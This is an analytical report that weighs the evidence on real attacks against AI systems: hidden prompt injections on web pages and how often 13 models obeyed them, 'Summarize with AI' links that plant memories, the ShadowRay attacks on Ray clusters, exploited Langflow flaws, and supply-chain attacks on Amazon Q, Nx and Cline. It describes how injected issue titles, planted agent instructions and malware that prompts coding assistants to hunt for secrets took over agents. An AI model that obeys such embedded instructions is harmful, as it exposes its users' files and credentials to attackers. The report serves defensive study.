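Sewani takes repeated templates as a sign of "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues looked at far more data and report no evidence of coordination, although they think the practice is becoming routine. Their reading is safer because injected text is easy to copy.

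Google found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If Google counted pages, one site that added an instruction to all its pages could account for much of the increase. The archive's monthly copies also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. It concludes only that interest in these attacks is growing.

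Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 66 per cent of the pages already contained an instruction a year earlier, 77 per cent six months earlier and 93 per cent three months earlier. Many instructions therefore stay up for a long time. But the figures are not evidence that the number is rising, because the researchers started from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and so missed any that had already disappeared. Removals are common. When the team reloaded pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements had gone.

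### What happened when models read the text

Only Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work. They took 100 distinct instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages where they had found them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the full server response with its headers, and a structured outline of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer from the 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising.

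| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) |
| Five medium | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) |
| Three large | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) |
| Two closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) |

Across all the models, that is 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The peak of 8 per cent that Khodayari and colleagues report applies only to the small models reading plain text, about 24 of 300 runs. Plain text is the riskiest form because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers, such as white lettering on a white background.

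The low compliance rates for the other forms partly reflect errors rather than resistance. About a fifth of the runs on HTML and a quarter of those on full responses ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models. Also, any of the 100 instructions that came from a header could reach a model only in the full response, where compliance was lowest, at 0.2 per cent.

Compliance in this test was far from harmful. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and still obeyed it, for example by switching to German. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would send $5,000 to a stranger. The two closed models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, so the results also provide little evidence about other companies' commercial assistants, which may have further safeguards around the model.

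In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested one hidden payload for Forcepoint on a single email summariser with no safeguards, and it worked every time. This is compatible with the low figure from Khodayari and colleagues, because Gibney chose a payload and an unprotected target for a demonstration, while they used whatever people had left on their websites, including jokes and protests. EchoLeak had already shown that a carefully designed message could get through a commercial product's defences. The low figure is therefore better evidence that the instructions now on the web are crude than that models can resist a skilled attacker. Google's search supports this, because it found few of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

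The study's two measurements give a rough idea of the present risk. If eight pages in a million contain an instruction and models follow 1.6 per cent of these instructions, an agent reading archive pages at random would follow one about once in every eight million pages. For a small model reading plain text, it would be about once in every 1.5 million. Real agents don't read at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates on job and shopping sites than on banking sites. An attacker can also increase the chance of success by placing instructions in material that a particular kind of agent is sure to read, such as the software packages that coding agents install.

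### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

In February, Microsoft (2026) found a commercial use of the same idea. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks the assistant to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations, so one click could influence advice given weeks later.

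Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of AI-related web addresses in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. One of the companies was a security vendor. Promoters of free software for making the buttons describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These 50 prompts don't belong in the counts of hidden page text, because they sit inside links and do nothing until somebody clicks. The assistant then receives the instruction as though the user had typed it, which makes the method closer to direct prompt injection. The method may also be harder to stop, since assistants are supposed to do what their users ask.

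Each prompt promotes a named business, so there is little doubt about who benefits. Microsoft states that every case involved real companies, "not hackers or scammers". It is much less clear whether the prompts worked, because Microsoft reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It gives security teams a way to search for clicks on these links, but does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. The post warns readers that "Your AI assistant may already be compromised", although it makes clear that its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a manipulated recommendation is hypothetical.

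These prompts would probably rate "medium" on Unit 42's scale, below a joke about deleting databases. If they work, they could do more damage than the joke, because the user delivers the instruction and may never learn that the assistant has stored it.

### From "unlikely to succeed" to "actively hijacking"

Google wrote that the activity it saw suggested "limited sophistication", though it expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilled. Four days later, the trade site AI News (2026) reported that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google's post does not describe any hijacked agents. SecurityWeek covered the post accurately, listing pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine promotion and helpful guidance before "some malicious attacks".

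In Forcepoint's case, the company itself began the exaggeration. Sewani shows that the text exists on ten sites, but not that any agent read it. He still concludes that every case follows the same sequence, in which an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* then reported that when an agent reads such a page, the instructions "will be executed as legitimate". In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, however, models usually ignored such instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, which overstates a rate of eight pages in a million.

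Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell products that block dangerous pages, so they gain if customers consider pages with hidden instructions dangerous. Google sells an AI model that reads web pages, so it has reason to reassure people. Google's caution is still more convincing, because it matches what the academic study found.

Some of the exaggeration ends up in security software. Unit 42's list of indicators of compromise includes an article about accessibility settings with hidden text, probably a joke for scrapers, that tells AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 graded that case "low", but OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, an entry in a threat database, repeats the article's address as an indicator. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* does the same with domains that Forcepoint reported, including the blog with the request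 for "cows". A company that loads these lists into its web filter will block its staff from reading the accessibility article.

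## Exploited flaws in AI software, and the public lists that record attacks

Attacks on the ordinary software that runs AI models are easier to document than attacks that hide instructions on web pages. The software often keeps a history of the commands it has carried out, while researchers who find hidden instructions seldom learn whether a model obeyed them. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported attacks on Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many computers, and named them ShadowRay. The attackers used a flaw that had a CVE number, but Ray's maker denied that it was a flaw, and this dispute affected which public lists recorded it.

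### An interface without a password

Companies that train or run large models often link many machines into a cluster. Ray, software that Anyscale maintains, divides the work among them. A user submits a job through a web dashboard or the interface behind it, and the job can contain any program or system command. Ray did not check who had submitted the job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run commands on the cluster.

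In late 2023, the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's missing authentication check, which Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) was not a vulnerability "or even a bug".

Anyscale reasoned that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the missing password gives no extra power to anyone who is allowed to contact the dashboard. It said protection has to come from the network around the cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines out. It had considered adding authentication, a check on who is making a request, but feared that users would trust a weak check and neglect their networks. It still promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

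This argument is fair for software that experts run on a closed network, but many operators did not run Ray that way. Oligo found deployment instructions, including Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, that set the dashboard to accept connections from every network the machine was on. That setting alone doesn't expose a cluster to the internet, but it leaves the firewall as the only barrier. Hammouchi and Lenzini see the same pattern across AI software, where makers assume a trusted network and leave the isolation to operators, which predictably leads to exposed servers. They cite a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services in which missing authentication was widespread.

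### What the job histories showed

Ray's dashboard shows past jobs, with their commands and error messages. Researchers can read this history on an exposed cluster, including any jobs attackers have run, so Oligo's evidence came from the victims' own machines.

The histories showed that intruders had repeatedly printed the file where Linux stores scrambled passwords. They had also opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attacker's that let the attacker keep running commands. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already had a reverse shell or a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. One mining command contained the attacker's username, which Oligo then found ranked 148th of 3,216 miners on a public leaderboard. Somebody was earning money from other people's computers, which counts as harm to a victim, the highest step on this reference's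 scale.

Oligo also lists access keys for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, the messaging service Slack and several companies' databases. The evidence of harm is weaker here. The keys were on machines that intruders could control, but Oligo mostly describes what a thief could have done with them, and gives no example of a drained payment account or an altered model. Attackers apparently wanted the clusters mainly for their processors, which would have been just as useful to them if the owners had not been using them for AI.

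Oligo dated the activity in two ways. The oldest reverse shell in any job history ran on 5 September 2023, and public scanning records showed that an address connected with the first mining program Oligo noticed had been accepting connections since the same day. The scanning records are much weaker evidence, because an open port shows only that a machine was listening. The job history is good evidence of one early intrusion, but it cannot show that attacks continued without a break for the "7 months" in Oligo's report, or that the same people carried them out.

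NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, was published on 28 November 2023, twelve weeks after that reverse shell. At least one intruder had therefore worked out the method without a public CVE record. This would not have been hard, since submitting jobs is Ray's normal function.

Oligo's totals are less reliable than its individual findings. It reports both "thousands" of compromised servers and "hundreds" of compromised clusters. Both can be true if it counted each machine as a server, since a cluster contains many machines. It also estimates that the machines and computing power attackers might have taken over were worth almost a billion dollars. This is a price for equipment, and no victim's bill supports treating it as a loss. The most expensive Amazon machine Oligo mentions costs $858,480 a year to rent, so the estimate is equivalent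 to renting about 1,165 of them for a year.

Oligo thought the attackers were probably part of an established hacking group because of the scale and sequence of the attacks. However, the attackers used a free callback service and a script that anybody could download, so the case for one experienced group is weak.

### How the dispute affected defenders

When a software maker contests a CVE, the record can be tagged "disputed", and the CVE programme does not decide who is right. Many automated scanners skip disputed entries. Oligo also found that Google's database of flaws in open-source software did not contain CVE-2023-48022. A company could therefore scan its software, get a clean result and still have a cluster that strangers could control.

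Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits when other kinds of scanner look inadequate. But its point about the missing entry was easy to check, and Google's database has since added one, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. NIST still marks the flaw as disputed. Even without a CVE, a company could have found an exposed dashboard by checking for open ports.

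Anyscale released a tool for that check after Oligo contacted it. The company did not dispute the evidence of attacks but described the clusters as misconfigured. It warned that the tool could miss a port if the owner's network redirected traffic, and that an open port might still be password-protected.

Ray gained optional authentication in version 2.52.0, about two years after Anyscale promised it. The same version fixed another flaw that weakens Anyscale's original argument. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a malicious website could make a developer's browser send commands to Ray if the developer was running Ray and visited the site in Firefox or Safari. Ray had a check meant to reject browser requests based on the software name sent with each request, but a web page could change that name.

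A firewall offers little protection against this attack because the browser is already behind it. Anyscale had said that security belonged at the boundary around the cluster, but this attack let an outsider cross that boundary without the operator opening anything. Requiring a password would probably have stopped the attack, since the website would not have had it.

### The second campaign

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported for Oligo that attackers were exploiting the same missing check again. They kept their scripts in a public project on GitLab, a code-sharing site, under the name IronErn440. Oligo could therefore read successive versions of the scripts as well as the job histories on victims' machines. GitLab removed the project on 5 November 2025, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. They lost that project on 17 November and opened another the same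 day.

The attack used Ray's own scheduling function to run a program on every machine in a cluster. Infected machines checked for updates every 15 minutes. The mining software limited itself to about 60 per cent of the available processors to avoid attention, disguised itself as a system process and shut down rival miners. Records from the mining pool showed regular payouts, so this case also reaches the step of harm.

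Oligo presented the campaign as AI attacking AI because the scripts contained explanatory comments and needless messages of the kind language models tend to write. That is a reasonable guess, but people also write such comments, and the attack would have worked the same way whoever wrote the code. The claim that the operation could have begun in September 2024 has less support than the 2023 date.

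The number of exposed servers is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz give it as more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. They call this a tenfold increase from a few thousand in 2024, although it would be far more than that. They acknowledge that some of the servers were honeypots, a problem Censys also found with Ollama.

Lumelsky and Elbaz came close to Anyscale's position on the main dispute. They wrote that attackers did not need a vulnerability because "they just used Ray's features as designed". Their company still disagrees with Anyscale about what to call the attack, but not about how it works.

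### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known official list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It created the catalogue in 2021 and directed federal agencies to fix the listed flaws within set periods, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing:

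- The flaw has a CVE number.
- Reliable evidence shows that somebody has exploited it in the wild.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker.

CISA counts a failed attempt as exploitation, even against a honeypot, but does not count scanning or a proof of concept. A listing therefore means CISA has judged that someone at least tried to exploit the flaw. The attacks may have gone much further, but the entry alone doesn't show how many victims there were, if any.

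Langflow, a free program with which people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen, has at least four entries:

| Flaw | When CISA listed it | What it allows | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | May 2025 | Running code without logging in | CISA's warning of active exploitation |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Running code without logging in | Sysdig saw attempts within 20 hours of the advisory |
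| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | Running another user's agent | Sysdig watched one operator use it |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 5 August 2026 | Running code without logging in | No details at the time of listing |

The March entry has the best public timeline. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers began scanning about 20 hours after the advisory, exploited the flaw within 21 hours and began collecting files of passwords and data after 24. Nobody had yet published working attack code, and Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) cites Sysdig's view that the attackers built their own from the advisory's description. CISA listed the flaw eight days after the advisory, so a company that waited for the listing before responding would have been exposed to attacks for about a week.

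The evidence for the July entry is much narrower. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes a single operator who put sustained effort into the March flaw and treated the newer one as a "two-request afterthought". CISA may have had other evidence, but this brief use is the only public evidence, and it is enough to meet the catalogue's conditions. The operator also inserted the prompt "leak api keys" into other people's agents, so the attack combined an ordinary software flaw with prompt injection, which the catalogue cannot record.

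The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) found no public details of the exploitation behind the August entry, so readers had only CISA's word for it. CISA has less to gain from alarm than a company selling protection, but its judgement is no easier for outsiders to check. A listed flaw also doesn't work against every installation. The same article describes an attacker who used an AI agent to attack a Langflow server through the March flaw. The server's restrictive settings blocked the attempt, and the agent then looked for flaws in other products.

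Further exploitation followed. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, by 1 September.

CISA's deadlines for agencies to deal with listed flaws also became shorter during the year. It gave them 14 days for the Langflow flaw it listed in March, three days for the one in July and two for the one in August. The likely reason is a directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer work on lower-risk ones.

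### The newest entries, and a missing one

CISA's list of exploited flaws includes other AI products besides Langflow. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports that CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, the gateway that InferD imitated, in June 2026. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added another LiteLLM flaw in September, along with flaws in Kestra, Starlette and SonicWall products. The headline overstates the connection to AI, since Kestra automates many kinds of work, Starlette is a general toolkit for web services, and SonicWall makes firewalls.

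According to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, an independent log of changes to such catalogues, CISA added three more entries for AI products in November 2026: GPUStack, which manages the processors that run models, on 9 November; LiteLLM, again, on 18 November; and MONAI Label, which helps people label medical images, on 23 November. Most of the other November entries are for ordinary business software and network equipment from companies such as Cisco and SAP. The catalogue shows that attackers target AI software, but not that they prefer it to other software.

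*Anyscale Ray*, an undated entry on the security-testing site Pentest-Tools, marks the flaw behind ShadowRay as absent from CISA's catalogue. Oligo had documented attackers running cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines and stealing passwords, which is stronger public evidence than exists for some of the Langflow flaws in the catalogue. The flaw is probably absent because of the third condition, that a remedy exists, since Anyscale had no update that removed the disputed behaviour. But advice to restrict network access might have counted as a remedy, and CISA has not explained the omission.

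The flaw used in the browser attack on Ray did have an update, and CISA listed that flaw on 17 August 2026. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that agencies had until 20 August to install the update or stop using Ray. A federal security team that dealt only with listed flaws would have received an urgent order about the browser attack but, if the Pentest-Tools entry is still accurate, no order about the open dashboard.

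### Lists built from other people's reports

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, includes ShadowRay in both ATT&CK, its general catalogue of attackers' methods, and ATLAS, its catalogue for AI. ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. This helps readers separate attacks from tests, but the label "incident" doesn't show how far an attack got or how good the evidence is.

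MITRE's ATT&CK entry, *ShadowRay*, gives September 2023 and March 2024 as the first and last sightings. It cites one reference for both dates, and its text closely follows Oligo's account, including the claim that this was the first known attack of its kind. Lumelsky and Elbaz later pointed readers to the MITRE entry and wrote that ATT&CK formally recognises the vulnerability. Because MITRE summarised Oligo's account, readers who find ShadowRay in both Oligo's posts and MITRE's catalogue may wrongly think that two organisations have confirmed it.

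The AI Incident Database covers a wider range of events, because an entry needs neither a CVE nor a technical investigation. Its editors group published reports by incident, and it is useful for finding cases of fraud, error and injury that security catalogues leave out. However, its coverage depends on what journalists and companies choose to publish, and several articles under one incident may all repeat the same company's post, as the headlines about GreyNoise's honeypots did. The database collects claims but does not investigate them, as the label "alleged" on its entry for Sysdig's report indicates.

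### Attacks without a flaw to list

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, part of a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a quarterly round-up of several kinds of event. The first round-up of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April (OWASP, 2026). It includes eight incidents, according to the news site Claw Times, and OWASP says it was not meant to be exhaustive.

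One of the eight is a breach of Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and the development of attack code, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. If the attackers entered through a known flaw in a government server, the KEV catalogue might list the server's software, but it would have no entry for the use of Claude, because following a user's instructions is not a flaw with a CVE number.

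The same limits apply to cases from earlier sections. The table applies CISA's three conditions to them as a test, whether or not CISA ever considered them:

| Case | CVE | Exploited in the wild | Clear remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139's stolen Azure keys | None named | Yes, according to Microsoft | Cancel the keys |
| Scam page with text for an ad checker | None | An attempt | None that removes the weakness |
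| EchoLeak | Yes | No known case | Microsoft fixed its own servers |
| ShadowRay | Yes, but disputed | Yes, with harm | Advice on settings, then an optional password |
| Hijacked Langflow agents | Yes | Yes | Update the software |

Only the Langflow case clearly meets all three conditions. Stolen keys work because the service accepts a valid key, and an exposed server may be running just as its owner configured it. Indirect prompt injection is harder to classify. EchoLeak received a CVE because Microsoft could identify and repair particular failures in one product, but nobody can patch the general tendency of models to confuse material with instructions.

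Even an ordinary flaw may have no CVE when attackers first use it. Hammouchi and Lenzini wrote that the key-stealing program InferD captured matched no single known CVE at the time. InferD saved it because a separate filter looked for suspicious features such as embedded code.

OWASP's round-ups cover more of these attacks, but readers cannot use them to count attacks. OWASP (2025) says that its edition for the second quarter of 2025 draws on online sources and direct reports, and includes research as well as documented exploits. For example, that edition lists a method for bypassing GPT-4.1's safeguards alongside a fraud that used imitation voices. The edition for the second quarter of 2026 also mixes incidents with technical disclosures. It contains six selected cases, down from eight in the first quarter, but the editors may simply have chosen fewer.

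### Reports that the law requires

Compulsory reporting could reduce this dependence on what companies choose to publish, but the laws in force in 2026 give outsiders little information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The term covers extreme events, such as the theft of a model that leads to death or injury, so it would not cover a hijacked Ray cluster or a page of hidden instructions. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

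The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities since August 2025. The Act does not require the authorities to publish those reports, and neither law appears to have produced a public record of attacks so far.

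## Malicious packages and hijacked coding agents

In a supply-chain attack, attackers alter a program that people already trust and let the usual update process deliver it. They don't have to find an exposed server or wait for an agent to read a web page. Between July 2025 and March 2026, attackers used this method against Amazon's coding assistant, the build tool Nx, the coding agent Cline and LiteLLM, the gateway that researchers' decoys had imitated.

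### What a published package can prove

Programmers build software largely from packages, bundles of other people's code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Anyone who holds a project's publishing token, a credential much like an API key, can release a new version under the project's name. A package can also contain an install script, which runs on the user's machine during installation.

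These attacks leave unusually good evidence. The registry records when a version appeared, and mirrors and security companies keep copies, so a malicious version usually survives after its owner withdraws it. Anyone with a copy can compare it line by line with the previous version. A malicious file in a product's official channel was also clearly offered to real users, whereas the PromptLock files that ESET found may not have been.

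Analysts can't tell from the file how the attacker got the token or what happened on a particular machine. Download counts help little. A registry counts requests for a file, and many of these come from mirrors, security scanners and build servers that fetch the same package many times a day. Even an installation doesn't prove that the malicious part worked, since some users turn install scripts off. Counts can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and pass it to hundreds of staff.

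### Amazon Q: a planted instruction that failed

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. In July 2025 an intruder planted code in version 1.84.0 of the extension. The code was meant to instruct Amazon's command-line agent on the user's machine, reportedly to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), first published on 23 July, described an "attempted" code modification and said no end users were affected. AWS revised the bulletin two days later. An intruder had used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release had automatically included it. AWS now said it had distributed the malicious code to customers, but that a syntax error had stopped it from running.

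Readers of the first version could easily have concluded that the code never left the repository. The revised version is more accurate, but the public vulnerability record is more precise. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the planted code ran when the user opened the extension, but the error then prevented it from calling the agent.

Anyone who kept a copy of version 1.84.0 can check this finding independently by comparing the file's hash with the one AWS published and then looking for the error. AWS did not say how long the version was available or how many people installed it, but it told customers to remove existing installations. No customer has been publicly confirmed as a victim.

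The intruder broke into Amazon's release process, and the code around the instruction reached customers' machines. But the instruction apparently never reached the AI agent, so the attack on the agent counts as an attempt on this reference's scale.

### Nx: malware that prompted the victim's own assistant

On 26 August 2025 attackers released malicious versions of Nx, which JavaScript developers use to build large projects. The versions stayed on npm for about five hours. Their install script looked for AI coding tools on the machine, including Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to find files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

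Nx normally has millions of downloads a week, but the attack lasted only a few hours, so that figure is a poor measure of its scale. The public repositories were much better evidence, because each one pointed to an account from which the malware had taken something. They did not always prove that an AI tool had helped, since the script also collected some credentials by ordinary means and could steal from developers who had no AI assistant.

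### Cline: an agent that read strangers' bug reports

Cline is an AI coding agent that its makers develop publicly on GitHub, where users report problems by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025, the team set up Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues automatically. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue, which would then be read by Claude, which could run commands. He compares this to giving every GitHub user that ability.

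The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. The sorting job had few permissions of its own, but GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share saved files. Cline's nightly release job reused such files and held the tokens for publishing Cline. An intruder who took over the sorting job could therefore replace the saved files and wait for the release job to run them. The nightly tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases.

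In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes a proof-of-concept test of the first step, which he ran on a copy of Cline's repository with his own API key. Claude obeyed the instruction in the issue title every time. Models rarely obeyed the instructions researchers collected from web pages, but Khan wrote his text for one agent with one specific job.

### Who knew what, and when

Khan sent Cline a private report and an email on 1 January 2026. He wrote to one of its developers on 8 January, to its chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February. He received only an automatic reply with a ticket number.

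Meanwhile, Khan's test copy was public, and from 2 January anyone who found it could read the issues in which he had tried out his injections. Bargury (2026) reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that Khan confirmed this after the attack.

On 28 January, at 03:51 UTC, an account called "glthub-actions" opened an issue in Cline's real repository. The name has an "l" in place of the "i" in "github", so it looks official at a glance. The issue's title began like a performance complaint and continued with an instruction to install a helper program from the account's own copy of Cline. About five minutes later the issue was closed under the new title "user error". It has since disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered the original text from GH Archive, an independent public record of GitHub activity.

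Bargury thinks the account's owner copied Khan's tests. Khan points out that other researchers had already published the general weakness, so somebody might have found it independently. But the issue of 28 January used the same invented name for the helper program as Khan's test issues, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the account's owner hadn't seen them.

Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline on npm and OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which told him on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

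Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, but the npm page they checked showed no active tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. That cannot be quite right, because Cline removed the vulnerable job on the day of the disclosure. If the token leaked through that job, the thief took it on or before 9 February and still had it on the 17th.

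Khan's article cannot have prompted the known injection attempt, which came 12 days before the article was published. His public test copy probably did, and a private copy would probably have avoided the problem. Cline had received his report almost four weeks before the attempt. It acted within half an hour of the article's publication, after more than five weeks of private messages had failed to get it to act.

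### Do the logs prove that the injection worked?

No published log shows the whole route from the issue title to the malicious release. The evidence for each stage varies a good deal:

| Stage | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sent Claude an injected instruction | The issue's text and time in GH Archive | Already well established |
| Claude obeyed it | Khan's tests on his copy | A record of the commands Claude ran on 28 January |
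| An intruder tampered with the saved files | Unusual failures in nightly release jobs, 31 January to 3 February | The altered files |
| The intruder took the npm token | The anonymous email, and the token's later use | A record of the token leaving the release job |
| The same person published version 2.3.0 | None that is direct | npm's records of who used the token |

The failures in the nightly jobs are the most useful evidence for the middle step of the attack, the tampering with saved files. Khan had written a free tool, Cacheract, that demonstrates this kind of tampering. When an attempt to use it goes wrong, a step of the job fails without printing anything. He found that pattern in several of Cline's nightly runs, including one that published to npm, and concluded that somebody had tampered with the files, perhaps using Cacheract. He called the sorting job "the most obvious path"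 in, but said that the first step was unclear.

The anonymous email is also better evidence than it looks. Anybody could have claimed to hold the credentials, because Khan's article had named them a day earlier, but the sender also claimed that they still worked. This was true of the npm token at a time when Cline believed otherwise, so the sender had either tried the token or guessed correctly. The sender was apparently wrong about the OpenVSX token, which Rizwan says Cline had properly replaced on 9 February.

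There may be no record of the commands Claude ran on 28 January. Khan had to switch on extra logging in his copy, which suggests that Cline's normal settings recorded less. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the sorting job to steal the token, but cites no log of anyone doing it.

Prompt injection is still the most likely way in. Someone tried it on the right target, signs of tampering appeared three days later in the job that held the token, and then a person with a working token turned up. No other route has comparable evidence. But this is an inference from the timing and from Khan's tests. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's blog post, instead describes Claude accepting the instruction and installing the attacker's program as though someone had watched it happen.

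### How the attribution changed in a day

Bargury investigated the Cline compromise with Raptor, a tool that uses Claude Code for security work. He writes in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* that Cline's low severity rating for the incident made him suspicious. He also published his working sessions, which is rare in threat intelligence and lets outsiders see how his conclusions changed.

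The tool's early draft, preserved in the *Claude Code transcript* (2026), attributed the "glthub-actions" account to Khan with medium confidence and described the whole attack as a controlled demonstration with high confidence. Khan then confirmed on X that two other accounts in the draft were his, but denied owning "glthub-actions". The tool's revised assessment was, with high confidence, that somebody else ran the account.

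A denial is weak evidence on its own, but the original case against Khan was weaker. It rested on similar timing and technique, and his public test copy explains both. The tool had also listed one of Khan's testing addresses among the indicators of compromise. Bargury asked whether that address came from Khan's article, and a search of the collected evidence found two addresses, one from Khan's tests and one that "glthub-actions" had used. Otherwise, defenders might have searched their records for a researcher's address and missed the attacker's.

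The revised draft gave low confidence to the claim that "glthub-actions" had published version 2.3.0, because there was no direct evidence of it. In the report published on 19 February, Bargury attributes both the injection and the release to that account's owner under a single "HIGH confidence" rating. That rating is reasonable for the injection, which GH Archive recorded, but the draft's low rating is more appropriate for the release, since the thief could have passed the token to someone else.

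Bargury also concludes that the attacker was a bug bounty hunter. The release did little damage, and the same account had just tried a different kind of injection on a test repository owned by the software company New Relic, which he says invited bug hunters to attack it. But attackers can also use such a repository for practice. *MegaGame10418* (Graveline, 2026) links another throwaway account to a campaign against eight well-known projects. That account had tested injections on a vulnerable New Relic test repository about a month before the campaign. Testing there is therefore poor evidence of good intentions, and a bug hunter who only wanted to show that the attack was possible could have stopped once the token worked.

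### Four thousand downloads

The content of version 2.3.0 is the best established part of the case. Rizwan reports that the program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, and that the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a free AI agent, to the user's machine. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, independently found the same script. It also noticed that the release lacked the signed record that normally links a Cline package to its source code.

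The version was available for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* gives StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. It also quotes Microsoft's threat-intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Microsoft gave no number, but its observation is better evidence of what happened to users than the download count, because it came from their machines and shows that the script ran on some of them.

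Nothing published supports the vendor's headline figure of 4,000 compromised machines. The true number could be well below that, because many downloads are automatic. Accounts of the case also repeat Khan's earlier warning that the flaw put millions of developers at risk, which cited Cline's five million installations. He meant mainly the extension for code editors, which the attacker never altered.

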